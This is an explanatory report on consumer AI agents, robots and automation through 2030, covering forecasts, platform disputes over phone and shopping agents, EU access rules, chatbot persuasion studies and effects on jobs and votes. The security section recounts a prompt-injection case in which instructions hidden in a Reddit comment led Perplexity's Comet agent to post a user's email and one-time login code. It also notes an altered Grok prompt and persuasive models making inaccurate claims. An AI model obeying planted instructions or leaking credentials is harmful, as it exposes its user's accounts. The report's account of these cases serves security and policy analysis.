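Ukraine planned to supply 15,000 ground robots in 2025, and forecasters expected 30,000 in 2026. Reaching 1 million by 2030 would mean doubling about every nine or ten months. Small attack drones spread at a similar speed once armies found a use for them, so a 25% chance of reaching 1 million is not absurd, though ground robots cost much more. Forecasters have become more confident about four-legged robots. In June, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a national military or state-affiliated armed force would deploy at least 5,000 of them at 40%. That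 number is small compared with yearly production, but the robots struggle in mud.

Forecasts for home robots are harder to believe. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers sales for household tasks before 2031. Its median forecast was 4.7 million, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.6 to 11.3 million. By October 2025 the estimate had fallen to 3.47 million, based on 23 forecasters. Reaching even that figure would require humanoid output to grow about 2.7-fold every year and every robot built to go to a home. Manufacturers could perhaps achieve that growth, but laboratories, performance venues and warehouses would have to stop buying humanoids.

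Small changes in wording can also move a forecast by years. In October 2025, forecasters expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032. But forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) did not expect a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy until July 2041. Most parents would probably expect a general household robot to do that.

The biggest recent change is in forecasts for cheap robots. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from about 42% the previous October (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). This reflects real progress, but the price condition is easy to meet, since Unitree already sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500. A robot could also meet all the question's conditions and still fail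 at half of the tasks it had learned.

### Scenario writers and sceptics

Scenarios describe one way events could unfold, so they should not be read as middle estimates. *AI 2027*, in which production reaches a million robots a month, is most useful for showing what such a build-up would require. Extending trends can produce equally dramatic results. Denain and Rivière calculate that if production kept growing at its recent rates, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots and 312 million drones in 2031. They consider the drone figure plausible but the humanoid figure much more speculative.

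Rodney Brooks is the most useful sceptic because he dates his predictions and scores them in public every 1 January. In 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The laboratory prediction has held so far, as he had not seen such a demonstration by mid-2026.

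In March 2026, Brooks added predictions that run to the start of 2036, published in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects robots' dexterity in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands". He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. He expects the success of driverless cars in the United States to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and on how often people have to intervene.

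"Pathetic" is hard to score, and Brooks will be the judge despite having a commercial interest in the answer. He was too cautious about Waymo's expansion this year. But his predictions about home robots have been more accurate than the industry's, and the evidence from 2026 does not contradict them.

### Which way forecasters tend to err

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, depending on the subject. Most underestimated recent progress in software. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, did worse than every other group he compared except the general public. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters overestimated progress on that year's benchmarks.

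Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how many humanoids factories would build and how much money investors would provide, with Bank of America's figure for 2026 as the main exception. The large overestimates concern machines doing useful work without help, from the driverless cars promised for 2020 to Tesla's Optimus. As Brooks puts it, "Scale has always taken Herculean effort." Building a machine takes money and components, but it can work unsupervised only once it is reliable, and more money improves reliability much more slowly than it increases production.

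Forecasts of phone software or robot production are more credible than forecasts of the chores robots will do. Reaching 500,000 humanoids in 2030 is quite likely, but it is much less likely that most of them will be doing ordinary work.

### Ranges for 2030

The ranges in the table below are rough estimates based on observed growth and on the forecasts that best meet the four criteria. They are not statistical intervals, and for some devices there is little evidence.

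The AI Plus target is little use for forecasting phone agents in China and no use elsewhere. If shipments continue at the third-quarter rate, makers will ship about 4 billion phones from 2027 to 2030. The low forecast assumes that a quarter of these phones can run a system-level agent, the central forecast half, and the high forecast nearly all. Far fewer people will use the agents regularly than will have phones that can run them.

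For glasses, all three views start from 9 million pairs a year, which is four times the shipments of glasses without displays in the first quarter of 2026. In the low view, shipments grow 10% a year, the rate China recorded for AI glasses and headsets in the third quarter. In the central view, they grow 35% a year, the rate IDC reported for smart eyewear worldwide. In the high view, they grow 75% a year, less than half the rate of early 2026.

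Warehouse robots are hard to count because many belong to Amazon, which passed 1 million in 2025. Subtracting factory robots from ABI Research's 13 million leaves about 5 million robots of all other kinds, which is the high estimate used here. Most will carry shelves or boxes. Forecasters disagree about robots that could replace the people who lift and sort. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one professional forecaster calls humanoids experimental, while another thinks a near-term effect on these jobs is almost inevitable.

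For home humanoids, the central view assumes that output doubles every year and that 15% of the roughly 1 million robots built go to homes. The high view uses Bank of America's forecast of a cumulative 2.4 million robots by 2030 and assumes that half go to homes, although the bank expects most humanoids to go to workplaces first.

| Device class and measure | Low | Central | High | Basis | Confidence |
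|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones that can run a system-level agent | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3.5 billion | Phone shipments, and how far makers extend agents to cheaper models | Moderate for availability, low for regular use |
| AI glasses shipped in 2030 | 13 million | 30 million | 85 million | Growth of 10%, 35% or 75% a year | Low, because one company dominates sales |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips | 5% | 10% | 20% | Waymo's growth; superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Moderate |
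| Drones built in 2030 | 30 million | 55 million | 150 million | Denain and Rivière: half the present growth rate, the present rate, or a demand shock | Moderate for the number, low for how many fly autonomously |
| Warehouse robots in use | 2 million | 3 million | 5 million | Amazon's fleet and ABI Research's total for all robots | Low for the total, moderate that most only move goods |
| Humanoids delivered to homes by the end of 2030 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 million | Early customers only, yearly doubling, or Bank of America's path | Low for the number, high that few will do most chores unaided |

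## Who controls an agent that acts on a person's device?

By 2030, perhaps 2 billion phones will be able to run a system-level agent. Whoever decides how those agents choose between shops, taxis and news sites will take over the role that search engines, app stores and large apps have now. That role is so valuable that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, even though users could change the setting.

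Companies that hold the position also tend to use it to their own advantage. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google twice under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms, once for favouring its own services in search results and once for restricting how app developers could point customers to cheaper offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

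An agent could have more influence than a search engine, because someone who asks an agent to buy a kettle may see only the one it picked instead of a page of alternatives to choose from.

### Who can steer the purchase of a kettle

If someone tells their phone to order a good kettle for under $50, several companies can influence the purchase or take a share of the money.

| Step | Who can steer it | Who can charge for it |
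|---|---|---|
| Waking the agent | The operating system's owner, who decides which agent answers the button or voice command | The operating system's owner, for the default position |
| Choosing shops | The agent's developer, and any shop that blocks the agent | The developer, for including or favouring a shop |
| Choosing the kettle | The developer, the shop that ranks its products, and sellers who write descriptions to appeal to agents | The shop or the developer, for sponsored products |
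| Paying | The developer, who picks the payment service | The payment service, and the developer through a commission |
| Buying again | The developer, who can make the same shop the default | The shop, through a subscription |

Some of these charges already exist. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans buy from certain shops inside ChatGPT and charged the shops a fee on each sale. It said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed.

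Owners would struggle to check such a promise. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a year and, on ten of them, picks a product that costs $3 more than an equally good one because the seller pays a commission. The owner loses $30 a year and would probably never notice. Across 100 million owners, that comes to $3 billion a year.

Steering can also happen without anyone intending it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock online store and varied where products appeared on the page. A product's position affected whether the models bought it, and different models favoured different positions. A developer that replaces one model with another could therefore suddenly shift sales between manufacturers.

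### Chinese apps refuse an outside agent

The conflict over ByteDance's Doubao assistant began in December 2025, when WeChat logged out some people who were using the assistant to operate the app. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that its existing security controls may have caused the logouts, according to Yicai Global.

ByteDance responded in September 2026 with a protocol that lets developers refuse automated taps in a whole app, on certain pages or for certain actions. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) describes a shift from opt-in to opt-out. For 30 days, Doubao could operate only apps whose developers had agreed. Since 14 October, ByteDance has been gradually extending its access to apps whose developers have not refused.

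By the end of that day the list of refusals had grown to 155 apps, 66 of them linked to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba. It included banks, whose main worry is security, and the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao. Developers did not have to give reasons. But 母 (2026), in *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作*, found that many platforms are worried about losing their visitors to the agent and being left with a small service fee, not about AI access itself.

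The conduct of the payment service Alipay and the ride-hailing company Didi supports that account. Both refused Doubao but work with StepFun, whose phone agent calls functions that the app companies provide. This arrangement is safer for their users and also strengthens the app companies' bargaining position. More than 100 apps have joined StepFun, but 母 notes that Taobao, WeChat and ByteDance's own video app Douyin were not among the first partners.

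Meanwhile, Tencent's WeChat began letting developers open their services to its own AI in June, and the first testers included JD.com, Meituan and Didi, according to 深蓝财经's *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (2026).

The dispute is unresolved. ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday, and developers can change their minds. 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) compares the protocol to robots.txt, the file in which websites state what search engines may copy. Robots.txt became a general standard, although compliance has always been voluntary. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the broadcaster that ByteDance's protocol would need guidance from regulators to become a general standard too.

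### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In the United States, the main dispute is over whether a shop can block an agent that a customer has sent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and broke anti-hacking laws. A judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026.

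An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. It thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity's tool had illegally "accessed" its servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

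Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent can therefore shop on Amazon while the lawsuit continues.

Amazon has lost only a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent, and it may still win at trial or on other grounds. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. The court also did not order Amazon to make its website work well for agents, so Amazon could redesign its pages or add checks that agents fail, as Chinese apps have in effect done.

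### The European Commission and Android

European regulators have concentrated on the operating system. On Android, Google reserves several abilities almost entirely for Gemini, including operating other apps in a background window. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants free and equally effective access to 11 Android features. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices.

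A person could then wake ChatGPT by voice and have it order dinner through a delivery app, as Gemini already can. With the owner's consent, rival assistants will also be able to use the screen, microphone and camera on the same terms as Google's own. Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

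Google has appealed to the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services. Under EU law, an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

The order binds Google but not the companies behind other apps, which can still decide which functions to offer. A European rival to Gemini could gain full access to Android and still be refused by apps, as Doubao was.

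### Security or lock-in?

Banks have the most convincing reasons to keep agents out. A manager at a bank in eastern China said that when an agent takes a screenshot to find a button, it can also capture private chats and pop-up messages, according to 金融科技日报's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026). Customers often can't reverse a mistaken transfer, and banks do not yet know who would have to cover the loss. Consent is also complicated, because anyone who lets an agent read their messages is sharing what their friends wrote too.

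Criminals can also take control of an agent. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Perplexity's Comet, hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed them, fetched the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both publicly. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw, but no developer has found a complete defence against this kind of attack.

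Google makes a similar argument about Android, warning that deep permissions for outside assistants would bypass important protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). But Gemini already has those permissions, and Google admits that hidden instructions may mislead it too. The risk is a good reason to test every assistant, including Google's, rather than to allow only one.

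Amazon's position has a similar weakness. Its Buy for Me feature places orders on other retailers' websites, and in early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sponsored products that an agent might ignore. In an AFP report republished by The Straits Times, the IDC analyst Kiranjeet Kaur said platforms want direct contact with their users because otherwise "they lose control to another party".

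Regulators and rival companies worry that people will be unable to switch assistants. An assistant that has learned its owner's clothes sizes, friends and routines over three years is much more useful than a new one, even a better-designed one. If the phone maker's assistant is the only one that can operate apps, a rival may never get the chance to learn these details.

The two sides' arguments apply to different actions. Letting any agent look up the price of a kettle creates little risk, but a $5,000 transfer justifies strict checks on who is acting and whether the owner agreed. A general ban on agents is therefore hard to defend on security grounds alone.

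### Could an assistant change its owner's politics?

An agent that shops for its user can also select and summarise the news. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. One edit was enough to change Grok's answers, whereas a newspaper would have needed many journalists to go along with such a change.

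*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on whether chatbots can change political opinions. The researchers recruited 76,977 people in Britain and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked for several minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

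About two months before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 people to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

| Experiment | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| British issues, average setup | 9.4 points |
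| British issues, most persuasive setup | 15.9 points |
| The same setup, people who disagreed at first | 26.1 points |
| Trump supporters, towards Harris | 3.9 points |
| Harris supporters, towards Trump | 1.5 points |
| Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing candidate | about 10 points |

Even the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect earlier studies found for American campaign videos. Americans probably moved less than Canadians and Poles because they already had firm opinions of Trump.

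In the British experiments, special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of information, but in the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained among the participants the researchers contacted again.

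These results may exaggerate what would happen in daily life. The researchers paid people to take part, so participants read arguments that most voters would ignore. Participants also reported opinions, which change more easily than votes. In a real campaign, they would hear replies from the other side.

In other ways, the experiments may understate the influence of a permanent assistant. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point in the British study, but the models knew only what participants had told the researchers. A phone agent might know about years of a person's messages, purchases and worries. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that the model debated more persuasively than human opponents when it had six facts about a person, such as age and political affiliation. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant.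 That study had only 900 participants, so it is weaker evidence than Hackenburg's, but it leaves open whether deeper knowledge would help. Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which an assistant tries to influence the same people for a year.

An assistant could also influence its owner without arguing, by choosing what to mention. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, changed the order of search results about election candidates for 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. The American participants were judging Australian candidates they hardly knew, which probably made them easier to sway.

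A much smaller effect could still matter in a close election. If 40% of voters used the same assistant and it persuaded one in 100 of them to switch from one candidate to the other, 0.4% of all votes would switch and the margin would move by 0.8 percentage points. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 0.9 points. No evidence has emerged that a company has used an assistant in this way. The effects of competing assistants with different leanings would partly cancel out, so the risk is greatest where one assistant dominates.

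### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A duty of loyalty would require an agent's developer to put the owner's interests first, much as lawyers must do for their clients. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposed such a duty for companies that hold personal data. Applied to agents, it would forbid a developer to let sales commissions influence which kettle the agent buys. Regulators could check compliance by sending thousands of identical requests from test accounts and seeing whether the agent favors products that pay higher commissions.

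Khan and Pozen (2019) argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the duties managers of an advertising-funded company have to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users. The duty would be hardest to enforce for news, because people disagree about whether a loyal assistant should show its owner news they like or news that would challenge them. Loyalty to the owner can also harm others. For example, an agent might reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four of them an hour before dinner.

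Portable memory would let people take what an agent has learned about them to a competitor. European law gives people a right to move data they have provided, but that right does not clearly cover what a company has inferred from the data. An agent's conclusion that its owner buys cheap kettles but expensive shoes may be more useful than the list of purchases. The exported file would also attract thieves, and it would contain information about friends and relatives who never agreed to the move.

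Access rules for rival agents, such as the Commission's order on Android, address lock-in most directly. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that Google may require rivals to pass a certification before they can use five of the features, including screen automation. Google will write the detailed criteria and can certify its competitors itself or approve others to do so. To pass, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a condition that outsiders can't easily measure. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to leave such choices to the platform.

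The Commission has limited Google's power somewhat. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, apply them without discrimination and decide on each application within four weeks. But Google can suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. A small company could lose its customers during a suspension even if it later won its appeal.

Access rules also do little about a developer's incentive to make its agent favor sellers who pay it. If every available assistant takes commissions from shops, people can't avoid this influence by switching assistants. Competition would help more if developers had to disclose who pays them, or if people were willing to pay for an agent that earns nothing from sellers.

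## What would the spread do to work, incomes and votes?

An assistant can influence votes through what it tells its owner, and machines can also influence them by taking over paid work. Some workers lose their jobs, or keep them with less pay or status. If government support makes up for only part of the loss, they may turn against the parties they hold responsible.

This sequence can stop at any point. A factory with robots may sell more and hire more people, or move its workers to other tasks. Good support may limit the anger. Voters may also blame immigration or trade instead of machines, or find that no party offers to do anything about machines. With industrial robots, the outcome depended heavily on the country.

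### Industrial robots and jobs

The United States is the clearest case of robots reducing employment. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. According to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs in its own area but 3.3 nationally, because cheaper goods helped employers elsewhere. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers in that period, so the national loss was roughly three jobs per thousand.

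Economists can't simply compare places that have many robots with places that have few, because a thriving factory may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead predicted each area's exposure from the industries it started with:

predicted robots added per 1,000 workers = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots it added per 1,000 of its workers)

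Suppose carmakers add 100 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries add none. An area with 20% of its jobs in car plants then has a predicted exposure of 20 robots per 1,000 workers, and an area with 2% has an exposure of 2, regardless of how many robots their own factories buy. In NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each industry's progress by its use of robots in other countries, so that American conditions would not distort the result. They also checked that the most exposed areas were not already following a different trend before 1990. One remaining doubt is that carmakers had 38% of American robots, so anything else that hurt car towns in those years could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for such causes, including trade, and found none that explained the losses.

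Germany, with far more robots per worker, had a different experience. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied nearly the same method to 1994–2014. German factories lost jobs too, but the effect was about half as large, and new service jobs fully offset the loss. Many factory workers stayed with their employers and moved to better-paid tasks, but those who had to leave lost a lot of income. Young people bore most of the burden, starting their careers in services because factories were hiring less. The losses were concentrated in areas with weak unions.

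In Japan, robots appear to have created jobs. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes a study that used changes in robot prices from 1978 to 2017 to estimate the effect. Welding robots became much cheaper while assembly robots did not, so carmakers had a reason to automate that electronics firms lacked. One more robot per thousand workers raised local employment by 2.2%, whereas the comparable American estimate is a fall of 1.6%. Lower costs probably helped Japanese manufacturers export more. Not every country can gain in this way, because one country's extra exports may reduce employment in another.

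### From exposure to votes

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied how people voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that similar people in the region had held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adding robots. By this measure, a young man without a degree in an old car-making region is highly exposed even if he has never worked in a factory, because a generation earlier he would probably have worked in one.

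Someone more exposed than three quarters of the population was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone more exposed than just a quarter, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That is a large difference, because average support for these parties in the sample was about 5%. In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and the same co-authors used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done. They also found that exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

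The result held after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status. But exposure to robots also seems to increase both, so the economic and cultural explanations are compatible. Radical-left parties gained from exposure too, though much less. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why the reaction favoured the right (Dolan, 2022, *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*). The German finding about weak unions is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it.

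### Why general-purpose machines may be different

A German who couldn't get a factory job could still find one in services. AI agents already compete for some office work, and general-purpose robots may eventually compete for service jobs as well. If both happen at once, there may be no growing sector left to hire people.

The early effects may also be hard to see. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while people go on picking and packing. Everyone still has a job, so the change doesn't appear in employment statistics, but workers may get fewer hours or less say over their pace. Most government support begins only after someone loses a job, so it wouldn't reach these workers.

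Economists would have trouble measuring the effect in the usual way, which is to compare places that have many of the machines with places that have hardly any. If robots and agents spread everywhere within a few years, there will be few places of the second kind.

But the older studies could overstate the effect of the next machines, because a slow humanoid with a technician nearby won't replace as many workers as a welding arm does.

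### Do fears about AI change votes yet?

Survey answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries show that in most of those countries the prevailing view was that AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) reports follow-up experiments by the same researchers with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces workers reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI, than those who read that it creates work. The experiments show that a description can shift attitudes immediately, but not that the shift lasts until an election.

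Other evidence suggests the link to policy is weak. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people various dates between 2026 and 2060 when AI able to transform the economy might arrive. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

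The link to voting looks weak as well. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who thought AI would replace their own job were not significantly more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. They were somewhat less pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, perhaps because many also expected it to benefit their industry. People who expected AI to harm their whole industry were much more negative. The survey can't establish causation. Google DeepMind, which employs Jacobs, supported it.

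These findings are compatible with the study of robots and the radical right. Anelli and colleagues measured the effects of machines that had already changed local job markets, while Jacobs measured expectations. Voters may react much more strongly to changes that have already happened than to changes they expect.

Parties have also given voters little to vote on. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments from 2023 to 2026 and found that fewer than 1% dealt with AI and work. Of the responses that politicians proposed, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and only 2.3% about compensating people who lose out. The radical left supported restrictions most clearly. Radical-right parties mostly favoured adoption, although they had gained votes from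 people exposed to automation. They can favour adoption and keep those voters as long as the voters blame immigrants or elites for their losses, but this will be harder if workers can see the machine that replaces them.

### What economists expect by 2030

The most useful forecasts of employment come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, because they separate what AI can do from how it would affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and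 physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts for the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one were:

| Scenario | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 level, for comparison | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Slow AI progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
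| Rapid AI progress | 59.3% | 55.0% |

Most of the expected fall by 2030 is due to ageing and would happen even if AI progressed slowly. The slow and rapid scenarios differ by 2.2 percentage points, or about 6 million people at the present population. In the rapid scenario, AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050. Even in that scenario, economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2030, partly because people who give up looking for work aren't counted as unemployed.

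These figures are modest for a world in which machines can do nearly everything. The economists' explanation was that companies have taken decades to reorganise around earlier technologies. They were far less sure about the rapid scenario, and their combined forecasts gave roughly a one-in-ten chance that participation would fall below about 53% by 2030 under it.

Young people may feel the effects first, as they did in Germany. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The cause is uncertain. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. If employers do adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners, the people affected will have no workplace to organise in and won't be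 able to claim support for losing a job.

### Drivers, car workers and data centres

Organised workers have already slowed the spread of some machines. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle, with support from the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow paid robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. Union influence has limits, however. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a person in heavy driverless trucks.

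Drivers have an advantage over many other workers because robotaxis need permission to use public roads, and unions can argue about safety as well as jobs. Workers in private warehouses and factories depend on what their union can negotiate.

The first big dispute over humanoids is at Hyundai. In January 2026 the company said it would use humanoids from Boston Dynamics, which it controls, in its car plants from 2028. Its Korean union replied that no robot would enter the workplace without its agreement. But Hyundai plans to start in the American state of Georgia, where that union does not represent the workers. A strong union can win limits on automation, as American dockworkers did. About 45,000 of them went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation, and their next contract ruled out full automation. It helped that their employers could not relocate the ports.

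Opposition can grow much faster when people have a nearby target, as the votes against data centres show. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A similar conflict arose in West London, where data centres were competing for scarce grid capacity and some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

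These votes are weak evidence about jobs, and activists probably put measures on the ballot where they expected to win. But the votes suggest that people will act against AI when the harm is local, the benefit goes elsewhere and a ballot can stop the project. That description fits a robotaxi depot quite well, but not a phone agent that reduces hiring at a distant call centre, even if the agent eliminates many more jobs.

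### Countries that are short of workers

Ageing makes robots more welcome but doesn't remove the conflict. Japan's working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s, and its nursing homes struggle to find staff. Economists used differences in regional subsidies to isolate the effect of robots, and found that homes that adopted them employed more carers and nurses, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). But all the extra staff were on non-regular contracts, so the robots may have helped homes recruit without creating many secure jobs.

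South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world and more industrial robots per worker than any other country, yet its car workers lead the resistance to humanoids. Their position makes sense because, although the country is short of carers, a 50-year-old assembly worker replaced by a humanoid would have to take a large pay cut to work as a carer.

China's government also needs machines to replace retiring workers, but about one in six young people in its urban workforce, excluding students, was unemployed in 2025. *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China*, an industry-level study, linked a 10% rise in robot density to 1.1% more high-tech jobs, and found job losses in traditional industries such as farming and mining. Chinese workers can't vote the government out or form independent unions, so they are more likely to express discontent by protesting or putting pressure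 on local officials.

### Robot taxes, wage insurance and shared ownership

A robot tax would make companies pay for replacing workers and raise money to support them. Its supporters point out that many tax systems favour machines, because companies can deduct the cost of equipment while governments tax wages. The main objection is that nobody can define a robot well enough to tax it fairly. A welding arm would count, but it is less clear whether a self-checkout till or an AI agent should. A broad tax would also discourage machines that make workers more productive. South Korea took a simpler approach in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for investment in automation. In the United States, Republican local officials were less willing than Democrats to tax companies' use of robots, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

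Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. A worker who goes from $50,000 a year to $38,000 might receive half of the $12,000 gap for two years. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American programme for workers displaced by trade. The programme shortened participants' unemployment by nearly four months, raised their total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. But wage insurance does nothing for young people who were never hired, and they may bear most of the losses.

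Shared ownership would give citizens a stake in the companies that profit, for example through a public fund that pays everyone a dividend. Alaska has done this with oil money for decades. The difficulty is the size of the fund. To pay 270 million Americans $1,000 a year from a 4% return, it would need:

270 million × $1,000 ÷ 0.04 = $6.75 trillion

A government could build up such a fund over decades, but is very unlikely to do so by 2030. A country without large AI or robot companies would also have to buy shares abroad.

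Economists and the public disagree about how far governments should go. Karger and colleagues asked both groups whether the United States should adopt particular policies:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| Better unemployment insurance, with wage insurance | 62% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
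| Guaranteed government job | 14% | 57% |

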